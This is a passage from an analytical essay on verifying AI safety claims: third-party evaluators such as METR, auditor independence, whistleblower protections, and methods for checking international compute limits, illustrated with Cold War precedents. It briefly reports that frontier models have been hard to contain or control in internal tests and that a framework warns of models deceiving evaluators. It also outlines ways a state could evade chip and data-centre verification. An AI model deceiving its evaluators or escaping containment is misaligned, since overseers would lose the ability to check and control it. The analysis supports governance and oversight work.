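METR has already criticised one of its hosts, which is the best evidence that it will do so again. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

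METR's largest report since the October agreement shows how much evidence redaction can remove. From August to October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw internal test scores and computing data and conducted about 15 interviews. It then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and on 5 November it published its estimate that progress was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to describe its access and to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, but it had given Anthropic the right to redact anything non-public.

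Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. In it, he adds that the project began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. The redacted report is therefore a poor guide to how Anthropic will use its narrower rights under the new agreement.

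McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. The alarming conclusion also doesn't prove that METR resisted pressure, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and investors may like to hear that a company's progress has doubled. One remedy would be to show the full report to a second group of experts, who could say whether the evidence supports the conclusion without publishing any of it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask for it.

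Developers have little direct financial hold over METR. It is funded by donations, with about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August, and takes no payment for its evaluations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that companies give METR free access to their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. Evaluators face greater pressure from the possibility that a developer won't invite them back. A similar worry had already influenced some of METR's editing of the Hugging Face report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

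### When the audited firm picks the auditor

Economists have measured how much this kind of dependence can distort an audit. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

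The trial randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system, and the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors then visited a random sample of the plants and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

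Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and most of the improvement came from the worst polluters.

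These figures show that a clean report under the old system gave an outsider almost no information about whether a plant complied. Before any audit, an outsider who knew the true rate would have put the chance that a plant complied at 41%. If auditors never accused a compliant plant, 93% of plants got clean reports and 41% deserved them, so a clean report raised the chance only to 41/93, or about 44%. False clean reports made up 52% of all reports. If the new system cut these by 80%, to about 10%, a clean report would raise the chance to 41/51, or about 80%.

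Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than AI safety. A second inspector can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but two careful experts may disagree about whether a model's behavior is deceptive.

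METR already avoids the problem of fees, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and nobody routinely sends a second team to repeat the work. This arrangement includes one part of the reform tested in the Gujarat trial but lacks the parts that would make an auditor fear being caught in a false report.

Credit rating agencies show what can go wrong when companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Before 2008, American banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate their safety. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The agencies had government approval and long reputations to protect, but losing a customer cost them money immediately, while the penalty for a bad rating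 came years later, if at all.

### Licensed private verifiers

Some people want the government to license private companies to check AI developers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version of this in 2023. More recently, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, has argued for what he calls independent verification organisations. The government would set safety outcomes, and the organisations it licensed would work out how to test for them. Developers could volunteer for certification and get some protection from lawsuits in return. An organisation that failed to ensure the outcomes could lose its licence.

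This proposal has advantages, since private specialists can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law and can pay enough to attract scarce experts. Certification could also give a developer a reason to grant outsiders access before an accident. Freedman adds that separating technical findings from political decisions would "insulate the facts" from politics.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that such a market would repeat the failure of the rating agencies. Developers would prefer the quickest and cheapest organisation, so each organisation would do the minimum the government required. Customers might not object, because much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people. The threat of losing a licence may not help much either. Governments have been reluctant to destroy large accounting firms because there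 are so few, and the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX's accountants paid a fine of only $745,000.

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl replies that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the organisations' methods. The Gujarat trial suggests a way to keep some of that competition, since its auditors could not compete for clients but earned more for being accurate. A regulator could plant known faults in test models, count how many each organisation finds, and give more work to those that find the most. Measuring accuracy this way would be harder for AI than for smoke. Random assignment would also not change much if only a few organisations were qualified. But without some measure of accuracy, licensing seems unlikely to produce reliable audits.

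Protection from lawsuits makes weak auditing more harmful. A wrong certificate misleads outsiders, and with this protection it may also make it harder for injured people to recover damages. A cautious version of the proposal would start with assigned auditors and repeat inspections, and offer legal protection only once the auditors had shown they could find faults.

### What thirty employees know

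Employees see what happens between audits. Suppose a developer makes a false safety claim, 30 employees know it is false, and each independently has a 5% chance of speaking up. The chance that at least one speaks up is then 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 1%, that figure falls to about 26%.

The difference affects both the developer and its audience. In the repeated game from earlier, a developer keeps its promise only if it values the next round at least 1 / (1 + *q*) times as much as the current one, where *q* is the chance of being found out. Employees' silence also becomes weaker evidence that a claim is true. The table shows how confident a rival who started at 70% should be in a claim that no employee has contradicted.

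| Chance that each employee would speak | Chance that at least one does | How much the developer must value the next round | Rival's confidence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 0.56 | 92% |
| 1% | 26% | 0.79 | 76% |

With a trust threshold of 80%, the rival should act on the claim in the first case but not in the second. A developer could also make disclosure less likely without frightening anyone, by telling fewer employees. If only five employees knew and each had a 5% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one would speak would be about 23%.

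Employees watch what happens to colleagues who speak up, so a single dismissal can make everyone less willing to speak at once, and one person who speaks safely can make everyone more willing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

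The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with it. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni later recalled that, in the same week, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised.

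Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without seeing the policies and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a sensible rule about secrets and enforce it more eagerly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. The effect on the remaining staff depends more on what they believe than on who is right. An employee who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe may avoid talking to evaluators at all. OpenAI could limit the damage by publishing the rule it applied, with examples of what staff may tell an evaluator, and by letting someone independent review the case.

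OpenAI had previously discouraged its staff from speaking out. In May 2024, Vox revealed that departing employees who refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the Vox report. Korbak said in November that Altman's September promise of access was an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to quietly walk back. He has an obvious grievance, but the published terms support him on the narrow point that OpenAI's assessors don't have the same access as employees.

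### What the law protects

California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing some employees for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Because the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, a false safety claim of that kind would count as a violation. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment for legitimate reasons without the report.

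Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on any investigation. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports received from employees, without names.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed that a promised pause had never happened would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the people an employee may safely tell. A safety researcher who brings a concern to the attorney general is therefore much better protected than one who brings the same concern to METR, even if METR could investigate it sooner. METR's six staff at Anthropic aren't employees of the developer,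 so they depend on their contract for protection.

Adding approved evaluators to the list would be a modest change, and it would fit the companies' claim that they want evaluators to find problems. A developer could reasonably ask the evaluator to keep its trade secrets confidential. In the example of the 30 employees, if the change raised each person's chance of speaking from 1% to 2%, the chance that somebody speaks would rise from 26% to 45%.

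### Fears that reach the press

Employees are still voicing safety concerns. On 24 November, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

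The report suggests that the October dismissals did not silence everyone. But telling a reporter anonymously about a widespread fear is much less risky than revealing that a particular claim is false. Only a few people may know that the claim is false, so the company could soon work out who disclosed it. Staff can therefore seem outspoken in general even when they are unlikely to expose a specific lie.

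Outsiders can also check little about fears that employees share anonymously. Nobody outside the companies can try the models, and Axios' readers can't tell whether the worried employees work on containment or heard about it secondhand. An embedded evaluator could find out by asking staff. At Anthropic, METR's staff could ask the people who ran the tests, whom the company has encouraged to talk to them. At OpenAI, Apollo could ask the employees on its approved list, but if anyone else came forward, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI first.

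## Can governments check one another's promises?

METR has staff inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither China nor the United States has inspectors inside the other's AI companies. When one government promises restraint, the other has to rely on spies, satellites and whatever the first government chooses to disclose to check that promise. Rival states have faced this problem with other weapons, and in a few cases have let each other's inspectors in.

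### What the two governments have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither military has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. It also doesn't cover AI that helps with intelligence and early warning, which War on the Rocks (2026) points out can distort a leader's view of a threat. A president could therefore make the final decision and still be acting on a machine's false alarm.

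Donald Trump and Xi went further in Washington in September 2026, agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither government has explained which incidents count or what it would have to share, and the White House gave no starting date for the channel, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

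Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also refused to share its technology because he believes it leads China by at least a year. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

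The agreement appeared in no written statement, according to VOA, so there is no text to show which version the leaders meant. China's state news agency reported only a more general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Yet the leaders could agree on a text when they wanted one, since on the day of their meeting Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed up to a joint declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war.

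| Undertaking | What the other government could observe |
|---|---|
| Humans control the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Nothing inside the command system |
| A dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Whether the meetings happen, and what officials choose to say there |
| A channel for incidents (September 2026) | Warnings that arrive, and a failure to warn if the incident later becomes public |
| Humans take part in military decisions (November 2026) | Nothing, and there is no text to hold anyone to |

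Trump's refusal to slow down is probably the easiest of these statements for Beijing to believe. It fits American interests as he sees them, and China can use satellites to watch the data centres being built.

### Finding a hidden data centre

None of these promises limits AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check an agreement that does. It assumes that leaders badly want a deal but that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars to get around it. Most proposals limit the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model, because inspectors can count the physical chips that perform them.

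The simplest way to cheat is to build a data centre and not declare it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how small such a site must be to escape notice. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building in satellite images. With the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or a supermarket. With the equivalent of 100, the whole site fits inside a 12-metre container.

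Whether this is good enough depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list treaty proposals that would ban training runs above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a hidden site would reach those limits in the following times:

| Hidden chips | Chance of discovery by satellite | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
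|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High, unless the state works hard to conceal it | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | Good, if nobody conceals it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Poor | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | Almost none | 10 months | 790 years |

Satellites could do a lot to enforce the loosest limit but very little to enforce the strictest. The loose limit won't stay adequate, though, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. A cheater could also try to avoid detection by linking several small sites.

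Satellite surveillance is ready now and doesn't require the observed country's permission. But the figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single public study, whose software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a determined state may also hide more than the study suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

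### Counting and tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines those factories depend on. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory, follow it to a declared data centre and check its serial number there. Cameras would show whether anyone removed it.

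Registering and inspecting chips would catch smuggling and false declarations. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin within a year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as deployable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous without other equipment. The main obstacle is getting permission. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests a simple supplement: asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. An owner who has secretly resold them would struggle to comply.

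Chips that companies have already sold are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. If one state had all of those, it could fill ten secret sites with 100,000 chips each.

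Chips could also report their location, so inspectors wouldn't need to enter the building. Several servers would each send a chip a signal and time its reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could have another device reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a secure version was at least two years away. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that owners of existing chips could decline to install the necessary software.

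### Confirming what the chips did

Even a perfect count of chips does not reveal what they computed. In Scher and Thiergart's main solution, the operator of a data centre records every job, and inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs in a second data centre that both governments trust. If the results match and the recorded jobs account for nearly all the chips' time, too little time is left for a forbidden training run.

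A site has to account for very nearly all of its computing. If a site with 100,000 chips can account for 99% of its computing over 90 days, the missing 1% equals 1,000 chips running for the whole period, or about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is three times the strictest proposed limit, though far below the loosest.

Repeating jobs also requires handing over code and model weights, even if only to a machine. Scher and Thiergart compare this information's sensitivity to that of nuclear weapons' locations. The trusted data centre still has to be built, and each government would worry that the other had tampered with it.

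In a cruder check that doesn't involve the code, inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict how much data passes between groups. Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering users' questions in text requires much less data exchange. Existing networking equipment could probably enforce the restriction with minor changes. But Scher and Thiergart designed it for pretraining, and it would probably work less reliably against reinforcement learning, which uses much of its computing to generate answers.

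Another approach is to record the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on the centre's external connections and calculates a fingerprint of the data passing through. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints. Later they pick some at random, and the operator must supply the original data to a secure facility for checking. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

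The design also protects the operator. A passive splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaking. Neither government has to trust a chip the other has made. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months, but they have not built one. The device would make it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the building, but it would not prevent the job itself, and it would not cover buildings that inspectors don't know exist.

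Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think technical methods like these could eventually give strong assurance, especially in combination. But they expect that, until researchers make much more progress, a state could evade checks built into the chips or attached to them.

### Asking the people who would know

Interviews and whistleblowers can expose cheating that cameras would miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of scientists who develop better training methods in a small secret data centre. Monitoring known chips would not detect this research, but a technician or a colleague might report it. People can also testify about whether a laboratory keeps vague promises, such as a promise to follow its safety rules.

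Scher and Thiergart rate both interviews and whistleblower programs as ready within a year. International inspectors would interview staff on neutral ground, and whistleblowers would need guarantees of asylum and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Someone who spoke up in the earlier example of 30 employees risked losing a job, but someone who exposes a secret military project may risk prison or worse, and so may their family.

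### Why states rarely accept inspection

Two governments that both want a limit on AI, and would both obey it, may still fail to agree on inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. When no form of monitoring does both, the two sides build weapons even though each would prefer that neither did.

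Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, although it had given up most of its banned weapons. Inspectors who could go anywhere to look for weapons could also learn how Saddam Hussein's regime protected itself, and the United States wanted to remove him from power.

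An example with invented numbers shows how a deal between two honest governments can fail. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each. Each is 50% confident that the other would comply and needs to be 80% confident before it will comply itself. By the formula for a clean audit, inspections must catch at least 75% of cheating for a clean result to raise confidence that far.

| Inspection | Chance of catching a cheat | Harm from what it reveals |
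|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at the entrance | 40% | 2 |
| Monitoring power and network traffic | 80% | 6 |
| Reading the code | 95% | 15 |

Monitoring power and traffic works because it catches enough cheating and does less harm than the agreement is worth. If the governments fear a catastrophe and need 95% confidence, inspections must catch about 95% of cheating. Only reading the code catches that much, and it harms each side more than the agreement helps it. A device that reduced this harm from 15 to 8 would make a deal possible again, even if it caught no more cheating. Designs such as Cankaya's are meant to reduce the harm in this way.

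AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because a single leak of model weights could give a rival what the agreement was meant to control, while an inspector who looks at a missile can't take the missile away. Trump's reluctance to "open it up" while he believes America is ahead fits this theory. The trailing side also has reason to worry, since an inspection could show how far behind it is.

### A ban without inspectors

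The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West got its first detailed inside account in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

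Tens of thousands of people worked in the secret program. If 30,000 of them had known the truth, and each had independently had a 0.01% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would have been about 95%. But many knew only their own small part, and the state watched them closely. A large secret AI project could divide up its work in the same way, so its size alone should not make outsiders confident that someone would talk.

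American officials did not always keep their government's promises either. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but in 1975 Senate investigators revealed that the CIA still held a small stock of shellfish toxin that he had ordered destroyed.

Inspections might not have stopped the Soviet programme. Laboratories that make vaccines can also make weapons, and Moscow might have refused to sign a convention that let inspectors in. Negotiators drafted an inspection system years later, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. If American officials were right, the inspections would have revealed enough to threaten security without confirming compliance, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

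### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that rival governments can sometimes check one another's promises. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had eliminated 2,692. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and could return to declared sites at short notice.

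One of the hardest places to check was a plant at Votkinsk, in Russia. It had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made a permitted one, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. American inspectors stayed at the plant for 13 years. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-rayed part of the missiles inside their canisters. They could do this without studying how the factory worked. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Utah.

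The treaty may have been easier to verify than an AI agreement would be, because it banned the missiles completely and finding even one would have proved a breach. A chip that trains a forbidden model can also run a permitted chatbot, and it looks the same doing either. A complete halt would be easier to verify than a limit, since inspectors could confirm that a data centre had no power, but it would also require governments to give up far more.

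The treaty also shows why continuing inspections can matter. They ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Other countries had to weigh American intelligence, most of it secret, against Russian denials. Continued inspections would have made it harder to hide missiles at the sites they covered, though they might not have settled the dispute, since they didn't cover every site.

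### Talking without checking

Confidence-building measures are voluntary, usually unverified steps, such as hotlines, that rivals take to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. War on the Rocks puts the September agreements in this category. These measures don't require either side to give up weapons or reveal secrets, so they avoid much of the difficulty that Coe and Vaynman describe. They can still be useful because even bitter rivals usually want to avoid an unintended war.

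The Cold War provides some support for this. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships. Barack Obama used the hotline's successor in 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. That case also shows a limit of hotlines, which can't make the other side heed a warning.

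War on the Rocks adds that a break from agreed practices may give early warning of trouble. But the warning can come too late. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports proposals from two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. Bessent's two descriptions of the November understanding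 suggest that Jiang is right to worry. The American participant, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, proposes that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure.

Jiang's third proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and another country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate within minutes. A hotline would let the first government say that it was still investigating, or that the action was accidental or unauthorised.

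A government's explanation of an AI incident may be false. Suppose a Chinese AI agent breaks into an American nuclear command network, and Washington thinks there is a 70% chance that it was an accident. If Beijing would always call to explain an accident, and would make the same call half the time after a deliberate attack to delay retaliation, a call raises Washington's confidence that it was an accident to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 82%. If Beijing would always call in either case, Washington learns nothing from the call. Washington would learn more if Beijing also handed over the agent's logs or shut the agent down where Washington could see it. The same applies to an American agent in a Chinese network.

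A call also has to come in time. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the "spy balloon incident" of February 2023, and Freeman says they may need days to agree on a response. An automated exchange of cyberattacks would be over long before then.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. American rules fall short. State laws give developers days to report an incident, and OpenAI's August warning to the White House about Astra was voluntary, so a president may not know about an incident in time to warn Beijing.

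Chinese officials argue that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, points out in The Indian Express that Amodei's plan for slowing AI development also calls for blocking chip sales to China and preserving the American lead. Beijing is therefore likely to judge such plans by their effect on competition as well as on safety. If American officials want China to accept inspections, it would help to separate the inspections from measures meant to keep China behind.

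### What governments tell their own citizens

Citizens have trouble checking their own government's claims too. In June 2026, an American executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, a Lawfare analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

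The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Without that information, Americans can't judge how good the government's testing is. A model released on schedule may have passed demanding tests, or officials may have barely looked at it. If officials hold a model back, the public can't easily tell whether the reason is a real danger or a political dispute with the company.

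Some of this secrecy is reasonable, as it is for companies' own tests and defences. The government could still publish which dangers it tests for, who makes the decision and how many models it has delayed, without helping anyone cheat. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes findings about particular models.

Chinese citizens also depend heavily on their officials. According to Zhao, regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, and some services need a security assessment before launch. A national framework also includes a warning about models that deceive their evaluators, but it is only guidance. The current rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside AI companies.

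Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that one aim of the talks with China was to share best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. If American officials share them, Chinese officials may learn more about how the United States tests AI than the American public knows.

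## Do rivals answer restraint with restraint?

A government that cannot inspect a rival's laboratories can still show restraint and watch how the rival responds. Osgood's plan of growing conciliatory steps and Kydd's model of reassurance both need the rival to respond, so it matters how often real rivals do. The Cold War provides some evidence, because American and Soviet leaders several times made concessions before they had a deal. AI companies have been trying something similar in public since September 2026.

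### Four Cold War first moves

Kennedy's move gave up the least. In a speech in June 1963, he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Neither side had tested there since the previous December, and American underground tests continued. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and within eight weeks the two governments and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), saw Kennedy's announcement and the matching gestures that followed as support for ideas like Osgood's. But Kennedy also said in the speech that Moscow had already agreed to test-ban talks, so the negotiations didn't depend on his gesture. The treaty may also have had other causes, since the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier and Khrushchev was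 quarrelling with China.

Mikhail Gorbachev made a larger concession and got less in return. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, invited the United States to do the same, and extended the halt several times. The Reagan administration carried out more than 20 tests during the halt. It argued that the Soviet Union had finished a round of testing just before stopping, that small underground explosions were hard to detect, and that America needed tests as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. In 1986 Gorbachev let American scientists install seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the argument about detection but didn't change the policy. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. Gorbachev's restraint did impress part of Congress. The House of Representatives voted in 1986 to halt most American tests for a year, but the measure never became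 law.

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The cuts saved money that his government badly needed, so even a hostile leader might have made some of them. But Gorbachev also withdrew river-crossing and assault units, which an army planning to invade Western Europe would want to keep. This made the withdrawal better evidence of peaceful intent than the number of troops alone. President George H. W. Bush spent months reviewing his policy, then proposed in May 1989 that each superpower keep no more than 275,000 troops in Europe outside its own territory. The Soviet Union would have had to withdraw about ten times as many troops as the United States. A treaty limiting tanks and other heavy weapons in Europe followed in November 1990, but by then revolutions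 had removed most of the governments that had hosted Soviet troops.

In September 1991, Bush promised to destroy all American nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range land-based missiles, and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. This was the fastest of the four responses, and probably the one that trust explains least. The Soviet Union was falling apart after a failed coup, and both leaders feared losing control of warheads scattered across it. The weapons had also lost much of their purpose once the armies they were meant to stop began to go home. Neither side agreed to inspections, and outsiders still don't know exactly how many warheads Russia destroyed.

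| First move | Cost to the side that moved | Could the rival see it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1963: no first return to atmospheric tests | Low | Yes, since fallout travels | A treaty within eight weeks |
| Gorbachev, 1985–87: no nuclear tests | Moderate: nearly 19 months without tests | Mostly, with seismic instruments | More than 20 American tests |
| Gorbachev, 1988: troop and tank cuts | High in military terms, though they saved money | Yes, by satellite and from the ground | An offer of joint limits in under six months |
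| Bush, 1991: short-range nuclear weapons | Fairly low | Only in part | Similar Soviet promises in eight days |

How much one side gives up doesn't predict how its rival will respond. Rivals responded quickly when they already had their own reasons to do the same, but the Reagan administration valued its nuclear tests and did not reciprocate. Going first seems more useful for showing that both sides want restraint than for persuading a reluctant rival.

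Four famous cases also make rivals seem more likely to return restraint than they are, because historians remember successes. When President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, the Soviet build-up continued. His defence secretary, Harold Brown, complained that the Soviets built weapons whether America built or cut its own.

### Osgood in the laboratory

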